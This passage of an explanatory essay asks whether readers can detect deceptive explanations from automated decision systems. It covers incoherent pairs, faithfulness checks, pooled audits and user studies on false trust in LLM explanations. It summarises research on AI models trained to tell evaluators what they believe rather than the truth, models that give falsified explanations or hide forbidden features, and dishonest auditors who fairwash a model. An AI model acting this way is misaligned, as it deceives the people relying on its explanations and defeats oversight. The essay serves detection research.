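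Learning the bank's decision on another profile would again halve the number of legitimate classifiers that fit. But even if she learned one decision for each of the eight profiles, one legitimate classifier would still fit all eight decisions. She could rule out all 256 only by finding an incoherent pair, which is two applicants with the same legitimate profile but different decisions.

### Whether the honest alternative is believable

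The half is a share of all 256 possible rules, but banks do not choose their rules at random, and many of the 256 would make no sense in lending. If each of the three questions has a better and a worse answer, a rule is sensible when a better answer never turns an approval into a refusal. Only 20 of the 256 rules are sensible. Of these, 19 refuse an applicant with the worst answer to every question, so her refusal has many innocent explanations. Only the rule that refuses everybody would refuse an applicant with the best answer to every question.

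The second applicant has good reason to be suspicious, even though a legitimate classifier also fits her refusal. But her suspicion depends on domain knowledge about which answers are better. Someone who did not know whether lenders prefer long or short employment could not rule out any of the 256.

The bouncer proof also shows only that a letter can't make a reader certain, not that J is zero. In the table of three reasons, honest banks send all three kinds of letter, so no letter proves deception, yet a reader can reach a J of 0.2. J would be zero only if a deceptive bank gave each reason as often as honest banks do. A bank that had studied its competitors' letters could try to do this, but one that always gave income as the reason would stand out a little.

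### The same problem in training an AI model

When an AI model writes its own explanations, its developers may hope to train it to be honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI that answers questions about the weather. The AI receives measurements such as temperature and rainfall, and its developers also want to know whether the sun was shining, which they cannot observe. Training might produce a model that gives its best guess, or one that gives whatever answer its evaluators would judge to be true.

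If the evaluators make no mistakes during training, an honest model and a deceptive one can earn the same rewards, and their behaviour gives developers no reason to prefer the honest one. The difference appears later, on questions the evaluators would get wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even with perfect feedback. The theorem does not establish how often training produces a deceptive model, and it does not rule out methods that examine the model's internals.

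### Liars who are not consistent

Schneider and colleagues' theorem shows only that some false decisions are undetectable, so many others could still be caught. In their experiments, they falsified decisions and explanations for film reviews and scientific abstracts. They then trained detectors on labelled examples of honest and falsified cases, which the loan applicant does not have. Accuracy rarely exceeded 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, when the changes to the explanations were very small, but rose above 90% when they were large enough.

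The label swap also works only if the liar is always consistent. If an employee reverses decisions only for people he dislikes, someone who compares enough cases might find the exceptions. Language models may also be inconsistent when they deceive. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that their deceptive answers were more likely to flip than their honest ones when researchers paraphrased the question, sampled another answer or added noise to the model's internal activity. This could help a user who can ask a chatbot the same question many times. The applicant has only one letter and no others to compare it with, so the bouncer proof still holds.

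A complete swap would also make little sense for a bank, because it would reject every customer it wanted and lend to the rest. The bank couldn't hide the swap by changing the words either, since applicants can tell they were refused if the money doesn't arrive. The trick is better suited to labels such as "risk class A" and "risk class B", provided that only the bank knows which is worse.

### A reader who knows what a cat is

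The label swap no longer deceives readers about animals once they know what a cat is. The table shows how the label for a photograph of an animal with pointed ears depends on what such animals really are.

| | Honest explainer | Explainer who swaps the labels |
|---|---|---|
| **They are cats** | "Cat" | "Dog" |
| **They are dogs** | "Dog" | "Cat" |

A reader who knows neither animal, and thinks both rows equally likely, expects either explainer to say "cat" or "dog" with equal probability, so the distance is 0. A reader who knows that these animals are cats can rule out the second row. She expects "cat" from the honest explainer and "dog" from the deceptive one, so the distance is 1 and one photograph is enough to tell them apart. Both readers see the same photograph and label, but domain knowledge changes what the second reader expects an honest explainer to say.

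Even so, her knowledge of cats only lets her see that the label is wrong. The liar from the proof says the animal is a dog because it has pointed ears, and so does the honest operator whose training data had the labels swapped by mistake. To tell the deception from an error she could help to correct, she would need system knowledge, such as how the training data was labelled.

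## What do many explanations and decisions reveal when compared?

The refused applicant can catch the bank in a deception without knowing anything about lending or the bank's model if she finds the right person to compare herself with. This could be a woman of a different religion who applied in the same week, had the same details the bank is allowed to consider, and was approved.

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
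|---|---|---|
| Income | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| Savings | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Time in job | 3 years | 3 years |
| Religion | A | B |
| Decision | Refused | Approved |

These two women are an incoherent pair because they have the same permitted features but received different decisions. The first letter gives low income as the reason, but the second woman was approved with the same income. If the model uses only the features in the table, religion must account for the difference. Le Merrer and Trédan compare this to a clubber who is turned away by a bouncer for wearing white shoes, then sees someone else walk in wearing them.

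The decisions alone are enough to find the pair, but showing deception also requires the letters. A bank that openly told applicants it used religion would produce the same pairs, and it would be breaking the law without deceiving anyone about its reasons. If an applicant finds a pair made up of two other people, she learns that the model uses religion in some cases, but her own refusal may still have been due to her income alone.

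### Why a pair always exists

Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a classifier always has at least one incoherent pair if it is not legitimate, meaning that forbidden features can change its decision:

1. Suppose that a classifier C has no incoherent pair. Any two applicants with the same permitted features x_l then get the same decision, whatever their forbidden features x_d.
2. Define a rule D that treats everyone as if they belonged to religion A, so D(x_l) = C(x_l, A).
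3. By step 1, C(x_l, x_d) = C(x_l, A) = D(x_l) for every applicant. C therefore makes the same decisions as D, which ignores religion, so C is legitimate.
4. It follows that a classifier that is not legitimate must have a pair.

A legitimate classifier can't have a pair, because it gives the same decision to everyone with the same permitted features.

The proof is short because an incoherent pair is a counterexample to the definition of legitimacy. It guarantees a pair among all possible applicants, but not among the people who happened to apply. With three yes-or-no questions as the permitted features and two religions, there are 16 possible applications and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 classifiers. The 256 legitimate classifiers have no incoherent pair, and the other 65,280 have at least one. Finding one pair is enough to prove that a model uses religion, but proving that it doesn't requires submitting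 every possible application, which means 16 in this example and more than two million with 20 questions.

### Features that the explanation scores at zero

Schneider and colleagues reach a similar result for feature attributions. In their Theorem 2, the explainer hides certain feature values, such as all religions, by always scoring them zero. According to the theorem, this omission is detectable if two inputs differ in only one feature, both of that feature's values are hidden, and the decisions differ. Only that feature could have caused the different decisions, so it can't have been irrelevant to both.

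An incoherent pair may differ in several forbidden features, whereas Theorem 2 allows only one difference. Someone who can query the system can use the first kind of pair to find the second. Suppose a refused and an approved applicant differ only in religion and nationality. Someone could resubmit the refused application with the approved applicant's religion, and then with the approved applicant's nationality as well. The decision has to switch at one of these two steps, and the applications before and after that step differ in a single feature.

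Theorem 2 also assumes that the explainer has given every feature a score. The applicant's letter names only her income, so the bank could reply that it was just giving the main reason. An incoherent pair would still show that the model used religion, but the applicant would have to know why the bank left religion out to decide whether the letter was deceptive or just short.

### A permitted feature that stands in for a forbidden one

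A model can sort people by religion without having religion as an input. Suppose incomes and savings are much the same across a city, but a bank's model approves 80% of applicants with northern postcodes and 40% of those with southern ones. Three quarters of applicants of religion A live in the south, and three quarters of those of religion B live in the north. The bank will then approve 50% of applicants of religion A and 70% of those of religion B.

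If postcode is a permitted feature, there is no incoherent pair, because two applicants with the same permitted details have the same postcode and get the same decision. Theorem 2 can't help either, since changing only an applicant's religion doesn't change the decision. Incoherent pairs would appear if the checker moved postcode to the forbidden list. Le Merrer and Trédan's definition allows this, but deciding to do it requires domain knowledge about who lives where.

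Comparing approval rates would reveal the 20-point gap in this example. But a model can use religion without creating a gap. If it decides 10% of profiles by religion, half in favour of A and half in favour of B, the two groups can have equal approval rates even though one profile in ten yields a pair.

Le Merrer and Trédan relate the two measures for the case where the same profiles are submitted under both religions. The approval rate is p with religion B and αp with religion A. If every profile approved with A would also be approved with B, the share of profiles that form a pair is p(1 − α). With approval rates of 50% and 40%, α is 0.8 and 10% of profiles form a pair. They cite research that adapts a US guideline and treats α below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The formula does not apply to the postcodes, where the two groups have different profiles.

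### Inputs that applicants cannot see

The first woman in the table may have missed a payment two years ago. If the bank learned this from a credit agency, the two women only look like an incoherent pair, and the model may ignore religion. A pair can also look incoherent because the bank updated its model between the two applications or an employee overrode one of the decisions.

Applicants rarely know the full list of inputs. Le Merrer and Trédan cite research that found up to 893 features in use for placing advertisements on Facebook. A dishonest bank can therefore defend any inconsistent pair of decisions by pointing to a feature that applicants can't check. Query access weakens this defence, because someone who submits the same application twice and changes only the religion keeps the hidden inputs constant, unless the change also affects what the bank looks up.

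Language models add another difficulty because they may give different decisions on the same application by chance. A statistical test on many pairs can allow for this. Arcuschin and colleagues, who looked for hidden influences on loan, hiring and university admissions decisions, used McNemar's test. Among the pairs in which changing an attribute, such as religion, changed the decision, it compares the number of changes in each direction. If religion makes no difference, changes towards approval and towards refusal should be about equally common. Among 30 changed decisions, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur by chance only about 0.14% of the time.

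Arcuschin and colleagues also corrected for the number of attributes they tested, and excluded any attribute the model mentioned in its reasoning, since its influence was not hidden. However, McNemar's test would not detect a bias if the model favours religion A in some cases and religion B in an equal number of others.

### How often a search finds a pair

Le Merrer and Trédan used the German Credit dataset to measure how common incoherent pairs are. The dataset describes 1,000 bank customers by 24 features and labels each customer as a good or bad risk. They trained 30 small neural networks on it, with an average accuracy of about 77%. Following earlier research, they treated employment, age, foreigner status, and the combined feature for sex and marital status as forbidden.

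The first test used profiles that the networks had not seen in training and replaced one forbidden feature with a random value. This changed the decision in 8.09% of 15,000 attempts. Because the random ages ran from 18 to 100, some of the resulting applicants were unrealistic, and a bank might recognize their applications as tests.

In the second test, they used only values from real customers, giving each of 50 profiles the forbidden features of the other 49 in turn. This made 2,450 comparisons for each network. Many swaps can't have changed anything, because two customers often have the same foreigner status, for example. Pairs were therefore rarer, at 4.25% even when all four features came from the other customer.

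If a share p of random comparisons yields a pair, the probability that n independent comparisons all fail to find one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep this probability down to q, a searcher needs

n = ln(q)/ln(1 − p).

For 99% confidence, q is 0.01. When all four features change, n = ln(0.01)/ln(0.9575), or about 106. The table lists the results for each feature next to the numbers Le Merrer and Trédan published for 99% confidence.

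| Feature changed | Comparisons that yield a pair | Needed for 99% | Needed for 99.9% | Published for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 245 | 368 | 490 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,703 | 2,555 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 | 368 |
| Foreigner status | 2.27% | 201 | 301 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 106 | 159 | 160 |

The published numbers match 99.9% confidence, except for a small rounding difference in the last row. The counts for employment and age also appear to be swapped, since age yields fewer pairs and so needs more comparisons. The search is therefore about a third shorter than the paper suggests, but still far more than one loan applicant could do.

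These numbers are for an average network, and the networks differed considerably. With all four features changed, the standard deviation was 3.13 percentage points, almost as large as the average. A network that yielded a pair in only 1% of comparisons would require about 458 comparisons. If the searcher finds no pair in 106 comparisons, she has good evidence against a rate of 4.25% or more, but much weaker evidence against a lower one. She might do better by starting with applicants the bank only just refused, because a small influence is more likely to change a close decision.

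The networks gave no explanations, so the experiment shows how often pairs occur and not how well anyone detects a lie.

### Comparing the stated reasons

An incoherent pair requires two people who match in every permitted feature, but the reasons in the letters can be checked by comparing people who match less closely. If an income below £35,000 is enough for a refusal, the bank should refuse everyone who earns less, whatever their savings.

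*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines two measures of this kind. Consistency is the probability that another case with the same explanation received the same decision. Sufficiency is the probability that another case to which the stated reason applies received the same decision, even if its explanation was different. In the paper's example, a system labels a photograph "savannah" because it contains a zebra. Consistency covers only the other photographs for which the system cited a zebra, while sufficiency covers every photograph containing a zebra, including one that the system explained by a baobab tree.

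Suppose 100 applicants earn less than £35,000. The bank refuses 80 of them, citing their income each time, and approves the other 20. Everyone given this reason was refused, so consistency is 100%. Sufficiency is 80%, because the reason applies to all 100 applicants but the bank refused only 80 of them.

A deceptive bank can easily achieve perfect consistency by giving certain reasons only for refusals. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that genuine SHAP attributions are perfectly consistent too. The scores for a case add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two cases with identical scores must have the same output. Two identical lists of SHAP scores with different decisions would therefore be a sign of tampering, but a list can be false without creating such a conflict.

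Low sufficiency is weaker evidence of deception than an incoherent pair. The 20 approved applicants may have had large savings, and an honest letter that gave only one of many factors would produce the same 80%. But if nearly all 20 belonged to religion B, the applicant would know where to look for an incoherent pair.

The bank can also make its reasons too specific to compare. If it blames "your combination of an income of £30,000, savings of £2,140 and 37 months in your job", that reason may apply to nobody else. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that outsiders can't verify explanations unless many cases share the same explanation.

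### Two tests that use stand-ins for the model

Schneider and colleagues developed two automated tests that compare all the collected cases at once and don't need matching applicants. Each relates to one of their measures of fidelity.

Decision fidelity measures how well a trained classifier can predict the model's decision from the input and the explanation, with a score of 0 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. An explanation can do well on this measure but badly on explanation fidelity, which measures how close it is to the scores of a trusted method. If the bank doubles the applicant's honest scores of 0.4 for income and 0.3 for religion, the error is as large as the honest scores themselves, so explanation fidelity falls to 0. But if the bank always doubles the scores, a classifier can learn to correct for this and predict the decisions as well as before.

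An outsider can't calculate explanation fidelity, because she would have to apply the trusted method to the bank's own model. The first test, ConsistencyChecker, replaces the bank's model with imitations:

1. Collect many applications with the decisions and feature attributions that the bank reported.
2. Train a set of stand-in models to reproduce the reported decisions, giving each one a random selection of between a third and all of the cases.
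3. Apply the trusted explanation method to every stand-in, and average the scores for each feature of each application.
4. Calculate how far each stand-in's scores are from these averages, as a mean squared difference. Do the same for the scores that the bank reported.
5. Estimate how likely it is that an honest model would be as unusual as the bank's. A low probability suggests deception.

The last step calls for the standard deviation of the stand-ins' distances, but the published formula gives the standard error of the mean, which is almost six times smaller for 35 stand-ins. Anyone who applied the formula as printed would flag many honest models.

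The second test, UsefulnessChecker, is closer to decision fidelity:

1. Train the stand-ins as before.
2. For each stand-in, train a classifier on 80% of the cases to predict the reported decision from the stand-in's explanations.
3. Train another classifier of the same design on the bank's explanations.
4. Measure the accuracy of all these classifiers on the remaining cases.
5. Treat the bank's explanations as suspicious if their accuracy is unusual compared with that of the stand-ins.

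Schneider and colleagues found that the classifiers sometimes predicted the decision from the input alone, and had to redesign them to combine the input and the explanation more tightly.

In both tests, the stand-ins learn from the decisions the bank reports, so the tests can't establish whether those decisions are genuine. If the bank swaps two labels every time, the stand-ins learn the swapped labels.

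### When variation between models hides a distortion

Two honest models can make the same decisions but give their features different scores. ConsistencyChecker misses a false explanation whose distortion is small compared with these ordinary differences.

Let a be the honest score for a feature and m the average score among the stand-ins. Suppose that the explainer multiplies the honest score by 1 + U, where U is a random number spread evenly between −k and k. Its average is 0, and the average of U² is k²/3. The expected squared distance from m is then

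E[((1 + U)a − m)²] = (a − m)² + 2a(a − m)E[U] + a²E[U²] = (a − m)² + a²k²/3.

The first term is present even if the bank is honest, and the second comes from the distortion. Schneider and colleagues conclude that detection is difficult when the first term, summed over all features and cases, is much larger than the second. For example, if the honest score for religion is 0.3 and the stand-ins average 0.2, ordinary variation contributes 0.01. Distortion adds 0.0075 when k is 0.5 and 0.0192 when k is 0.8. The test actually compares the amount distortion adds with how much the stand-ins' own distances vary, so a small distortion could still stand out if all the stand-ins were about equally far from the average.

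If the bank sets the score to zero instead, the squared distance is m². Schneider and colleagues infer that omitting one important feature is easier to detect than omitting several minor ones. When the stand-ins agree with the bank's model, hiding two features with scores of m each adds 2m² to the squared distance, while hiding one with a score of 2m adds 4m².

But the stand-ins may not agree with it. Suppose they can reproduce most of the decisions from postcodes and give religion an average score of only 0.1. The squared distance from that average would be 0.04 for the bank's honest score of 0.3 and 0.01 for a false score of 0, so the false score would look more normal. This happens whenever the stand-ins' average, m, is less than half of the honest score, a.

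*Rule of Thumb* (2026) provides evidence that the choice of imitation model matters. It revisits an audit of Amazon's product recommendations by the news organization The Markup and compares several imitation models. The models' predictions agreed, but the models differed considerably in which features were most important. A method that relies on imitation models may therefore describe those models better than the original system.

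### What the automated tests detected

Schneider and colleagues tried both methods on film reviews and on scientific abstracts from seven fields, using 35 networks that differed in size, number of layers and amount of training data. They distorted the scores of individual words, or set the scores of randomly chosen words to zero. For film reviews with distorted scores, they could reliably detect every deceptive model only when k reached 0.8, which means multiplying each score by a random number between 0.2 and 1.8. Abstracts required somewhat stronger distortions.

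ConsistencyChecker did much better than UsefulnessChecker when words were missing, and reliably detected even small omissions. The omitted words were chosen at random, so the experiment did not test a case like a bank hiding one particular feature, such as religion, for which postcode may be a good substitute. Schneider and colleagues report probabilities instead of hits and false alarms, so Youden's J can't be calculated from their results.

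Neither test needs examples of known lies or knowledge of what the labels mean, but both require the complete inputs, a trusted explanation method and a good idea of what kind of model the bank uses. Detection was easier when the stand-ins all had the same design and differed only in their training data. Someone who knows the design of the bank's model can narrow the choice of stand-ins this way, but that is a form of system knowledge.

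The supervised detectors, which learned from labelled examples, required different knowledge. They received the text, the score of each word and the reported decision. They rarely exceeded 60% accuracy on slight changes but exceeded 90% on larger ones. With equal numbers of honest and false cases, 60% accuracy corresponds to a J of 0.2 and 90% to a J of 0.8. The detectors often still did better than guessing when the researchers replaced 32% of the labels with wrong ones.

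Someone who knows both the subject and the explanation method has to produce those labels. The task was also easier in one respect than catching a dishonest bank, because the researchers used only texts that the honest model had classified correctly. Every false decision was therefore also a wrong answer, which a detector could catch by learning what a positive review looks like. The bank's refusal of the applicant might not be wrong in that sense.

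### Applicants who pool their cases

One person rarely has enough cases for any of these comparisons, so applicants might combine theirs. Suppose a bank uses 20 yes-or-no questions as its permitted features, and all combinations of answers are equally common. Among 1,000 applicants there are 499,500 possible pairs, but on average fewer than one pair would match on every question. With 10,000 applicants, about 48 pairs would match. If half of these differed in religion, and the model treated 5% of those differently, the group could expect to find about one incoherent pair. Real applicants resemble one another more than this, which makes matches more common, but exact incomes and savings make perfect matches rarer.

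In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how many cases a group would need to check explanations that hold only for similar applicants. They treat each explanation as a simple rule and the region where it is supposed to apply. To test it, the group needs other cases inside that region to compare the rule with the model's decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, in the worst case, the number of cases needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population that the smallest region covers.

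If every region contains at least 1% of applicants, a sample of 1,000 cases will include about ten or more from each. But the same sample will probably include nobody else to compare from a region that contains only one applicant in a million. Regions can become this small quickly as the number of features grows. In a constructed example with d features, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that a linear explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of all cases. With 24 features, that limit is about one case in 94 billion.

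Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that such explanations are trustworthy. Pooling can still be useful, because the theorem concerns estimates of how often the explanations fail, while one incoherent pair is enough to prove that a model uses a forbidden feature. They also accept that it may be possible to check some explanations when the data is a table with few features.

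Submitting invented applications would give a group more cases, but the bank can limit how many it accepts or ban people who send too many. Companies that sell access to a language model usually charge for each query. Pooling real cases avoids some of these problems, but members would have to reveal their income, debts and religion to one another.

In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) avoid sharing individual cases by having each participant report only four numbers: for each of two groups, how many people it submitted and how many of them received a positive decision. The overall difference between the groups' approval rates can be calculated from the totals. However, nobody can look for incoherent pairs, because the counts don't show which applicants were alike.

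The combined difference can also mislead. Suppose one charity helps 90 applicants of religion A and 10 of religion B, and the bank approves half of each group. A second charity helps 10 of religion A and 90 of religion B, and the bank approves 80% of each. Neither charity sees a difference between the religions, but together they find approval rates of 53% for religion A and 77% for religion B. Perhaps the bank approved more of the second charity's clients because they have higher incomes, which the counts don't include.

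The participants must also trust one another's numbers. Biswas and colleagues simulated an audit of a language model that classified online comments as toxic or not, with a true difference of 22.8 percentage points between comments about Christians and Muslims. Even with 20 honest participants, two dishonest ones who invented their counts made the model look fair (fairwashing), and a third reversed the direction of the difference. The invented numbers were plausible because honest participants also had very different collections of comments. Biswas and colleagues propose giving less weight to participants whose reports don't fit their own earlier ones, which requires several rounds of reports from each.

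## How much does knowledge of the subject help?

A refused applicant who finds nobody to compare herself with can still show her letter to a mortgage broker. The broker has never seen the bank's model, but after thirty years of arranging loans he knows four things that can each expose a different deception: what the bank's terms mean, which claims about lending are true, how often lenders refuse people like her, and what a full explanation of a refusal usually mentions.

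### What the broker can add

Knowing what the labels mean lets the broker detect a swap. If lenders generally use the same names for their risk classes, he knows which class is the worst, and he will notice when a customer with a steady job and no debts ends up in it.

Someone who knows the subject can spot a false premise, such as the chatbot's invented claim that no lender may offer the loan on an income below £45,000. The applicant checks the claim and finds nothing wrong with it, but the broker knows it is false because they arranged one of these loans for someone earning less last week.

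A refusal can be suspicious if honest banks rarely refuse similar applicants, even when every sentence in the letter is plausible. Suppose that one bank in ten discriminates against the applicant's religion. Honest banks refuse 10% of people with her income and record, while discriminating banks refuse 50% of those who share her religion. Her refusal then raises the probability that her bank discriminates from 10% to about 36%. If honest banks refused 80% of such people and discriminating banks 90%, the probability would rise only to about 11%. An applicant who doesn't know how often honest banks refuse people like her can't tell which case applies.

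Finally, the broker knows that lenders look at existing debts and past repayments as well as income. A letter that mentions only income looks incomplete to him, and he can tell the applicant what to ask about. This is his weakest clue, because honest banks also send short letters. He may also guess wrongly about what is missing, since a letter that leaves out debts gives him no reason to suspect that the bank considered religion.

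### Exam problems that few readers could solve

To measure how explanations affect people who lack domain knowledge, researchers need questions that participants can understand but not answer. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Their participants, recruited online, were high school graduates, who had studied these subjects but would struggle with problems this hard.

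Each participant saw eight problems with answers by DeepSeek R1, a language model from 2025, and judged whether each answer was correct. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for every correct judgement on top of their basic pay, so they had a reason to read carefully.

The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the reasoning trace, the long text of intermediate steps that R1 produces before it answers, and a third saw a short summary of the trace. The last two groups saw an explanation that a second model wrote afterwards, which argued that the answer was correct for one group and gave arguments for and against it for the other.

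R1's wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, so most of the experiment concerns error rather than deception. The one-sided argument comes closest to a deceptive explanation, because the second model was told to explain why the answer was correct whether or not it was.

Youden's J in the table is the share of right answers that participants accepted minus the share of wrong answers that they accepted. Since half of the answers were wrong, J equals twice the accuracy minus 1. "False trust" is the paper's term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

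| What participants saw | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.06 | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 58.3% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.16 | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.15 | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.21 | 41.9% |
| Arguments on both sides | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.21 | 40.9% |

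(Some of the accuracies don't quite match the acceptance rates. The paper's appendix gives slightly different accuracies, such as 53.1% for the answer alone, which do match.)

### Whether only two-sided explanations help

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people told right answers from wrong ones equally well with two-sided explanations and with reasoning traces (J = 0.21 for both), and the other two kinds of explanation also scored higher than the answer alone. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided explanations help people judge answers.

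The paper also reports that two-sided explanations were the only condition in which people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than with the answer alone. But the table shows that people did both with the summary and the full trace too, although with the full trace they accepted only 0.2 percentage points fewer wrong answers.

False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues suggest that these participants knew too little to judge an answer by itself. But the study assigned people to conditions at random, so the other groups should have known about as little. If the difference is real, the explanations must have given people something they could use to judge the answer.

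The differences could also be due to chance. In the appendix, accuracy is 7.3 percentage points higher with two-sided explanations than with the answer alone, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.6 to 17.0. The effect is significant in a regression that allows for differences between people and between problems. In that regression, the odds of a correct judgement with the answer alone are 0.72 times the odds with a two-sided explanation (p = 0.032, interval 0.53 to 0.97).

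That interval is surprisingly narrow. The percentages correspond to 116 correct judgements out of 192 with two-sided explanations and 102 out of 192 with the answer alone. If all the judgements were independent, these counts would give an odds ratio of 0.74 and an interval from about 0.50 to 1.11. The interval is usually wider when the same person makes several judgements.

In the same regression, reasoning traces and two-sided explanations barely differ (odds ratio 1.01, p = 0.933), so any evidence it gives that two-sided explanations help is about equally good evidence that traces do.

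Two-sided explanations seem to change how readily people accept an answer. Given 100 right and 100 wrong answers, readers of a trace would accept 75 of the right ones and 54 of the wrong ones, while readers of a two-sided explanation would accept about 68 and 47. They would wrongly accept about seven fewer answers and wrongly reject about seven more. This doesn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it is a good trade if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might for a patient choosing a drug.

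Two-sided explanations do better in the comparison with one-sided arguments. In the regression, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided argument (p = 0.017). People who hear only the case for an answer may well be easier to mislead than people who also hear the case against it. But even here, the interval for the appendix's simpler comparison includes no difference.

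### Readers who already knew the answer

Before seeing R1's answer, participants said whether they could answer each problem immediately, might solve it with more time, or could not solve it. Their accuracy in judging R1's answers was as follows.

| Participant's rating | Answer only | Argument for | Summary | Trace | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer immediately | 80.0% | 76.9% | 79.2% | 63.6% | 61.5% |
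| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 61.0% | 51.8% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Cannot solve it | 46.7% | 51.2% | 57.0% | 58.9% | 56.7% |

Among people who saw only the answer, those who said they knew it were right 80% of the time, and the rest did slightly worse than chance. This gap of about 33 percentage points is far larger than the overall effect of any explanation in the study. If right and wrong answers were equally common in each row, J would be 0.60 for the first row and slightly negative for the other two.

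Comparing people who said they knew the answer with those who didn't probably overstates how much knowledge helps. People are more likely to say they know the answer to an easy problem, and R1's mistakes on easy problems may be easier to spot. Those who said they knew the answer also had to write it down before they saw R1's, so they could compare the two, while the others saw R1's answer without first writing their own.

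People who claim to know an answer can also be mistaken. In the answer-only group, 29.2% of the answers that these confident participants accepted were wrong. Similarly, in Danry and colleagues' study of news headlines, people who considered themselves knowledgeable gained little protection against deceptive explanations.

The lower scores in the first row are weak evidence that traces and two-sided explanations harm people who already know the answer, though a convincing argument might talk someone out of a correct belief. The 61.5% for two-sided explanations fits just 8 correct judgements out of 13, so two or three more would have removed most of the difference.

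People who didn't know the answer did better with every kind of explanation than without one. Those who couldn't solve the problem at all scored 58.9% with the reasoning trace and 46.7% with the answer alone. They may have been able to follow some steps, such as the arithmetic, even though they couldn't have found the method themselves.

Palod and colleagues also asked whether each explanation helped participants understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, which another model wrote afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. R1's answers were somewhat more likely to be right when participants found the trace helpful. The published percentages imply that R1 was right in about 55% of those cases and about 44% of the others. If participants had rejected every answer with an unhelpful trace and accepted the rest, J would have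 been about 0.11, roughly half of what they achieved by judging the answers directly.

### Trust in right and wrong answers

In a larger study, *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 adults 40 multiple-choice questions each, on subjects from medicine to history. Each question came with an AI's answer and an explanation of two to five sentences. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. The explanations for the wrong answers were deceptive, because the researchers had instructed a language model to justify an answer they knew to be false. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they had mainly based the rating on, such as the explanation or their own knowledge.

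The paper's main finding is that people trusted right and wrong answers almost equally. In the roughly 65% of cases where they based their rating on the explanation, average trust was 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones. The difference was not significant.

This comparison leaves out many of the cases in which participants may have noticed a mistake. Someone who recognizes a wrong answer will probably say they relied on their own knowledge, so their rating isn't counted among those based on the explanation. Across all ratings, people trusted right answers 0.37 points more than wrong ones, a small but significant difference.

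When people based their ratings on their own knowledge, the gap between right answers (5.76 on average) and wrong ones (4.47) was larger. Fan and colleagues describe this as a sharp drop in trust when the answer was wrong, but people who relied on their knowledge trusted wrong answers about as much as people who relied on the explanation (4.47 and 4.53). The main difference was that they trusted right answers more, so on average knowledge helped people confirm right answers more than it helped them detect wrong ones. The 4.47 average may combine low ratings from people who firmly rejected a wrong answer with high ratings from people who mistakenly believed they knew it was right.

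How well people told right from wrong also depended heavily on the questions.

| Questions | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4.98 | 3.69 | 1.29 |
| Hard | 4.53 | 4.73 | −0.20 |
| Politics and history | 5.00 | 3.71 | 1.29 |
| Social sciences and law | 5.04 | 3.92 | 1.12 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 | 1.03 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 | −0.34 |
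| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 | −0.51 |

People trusted wrong answers more than right ones on hard questions and on questions about medicine or business. On these questions, a reader who flagged the explanations she trusted least would probably have flagged more honest ones than deceptive ones.

Fan and colleagues suggest that people are easier to mislead in fields that rely on facts, and better at catching mistakes where they can follow the reasoning. History doesn't fit this well, since it is full of facts but produced one of the largest differences in the right direction. The paper reports difficulty and field separately, so the medical questions may just have been harder. People who write multiple-choice exams also choose wrong options to tempt those who half know the subject, and they may do this better in some fields than in others. The researchers made their wrong answers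 even more convincing by discarding the explanations that an automated judge rated least trustworthy.

### Education, age and scepticism

In the study by Fan and colleagues, people with a bachelor's degree trusted right answers 0.56 points more than wrong ones, and people with a master's degree trusted them 0.59 points more. For people with less formal education, the difference was 0.19 points. When participants were grouped by age, the difference was 0.14 points for those aged 18 to 24, between 0.57 and 0.60 for those aged 45 to 64, and 1.07 for the small group aged 65 and over.

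These effects may partly be the same one. The researchers recruited from a university as well as an online labour market, so some of the youngest participants may not have had a degree yet. The significance tests treated each person's 40 ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. A degree also doesn't imply knowledge of every subject in the test, since a lawyer, for example, has no particular advantage on a question about anatomy.

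The paper also lists people with high initial trust in AI among the most vulnerable. Their trust in wrong answers was 4.61, higher than that of most participants, but their trust in right answers was 5.78. The difference of 1.17 points is about twice that for people with a master's degree. They were more trusting in general, but also better than most at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Fan and colleagues point out that they tested no trained professionals, such as doctors or lawyers. Their results are about how ordinary readers use what they happen to know.

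### Knowledge that readers have but don't use

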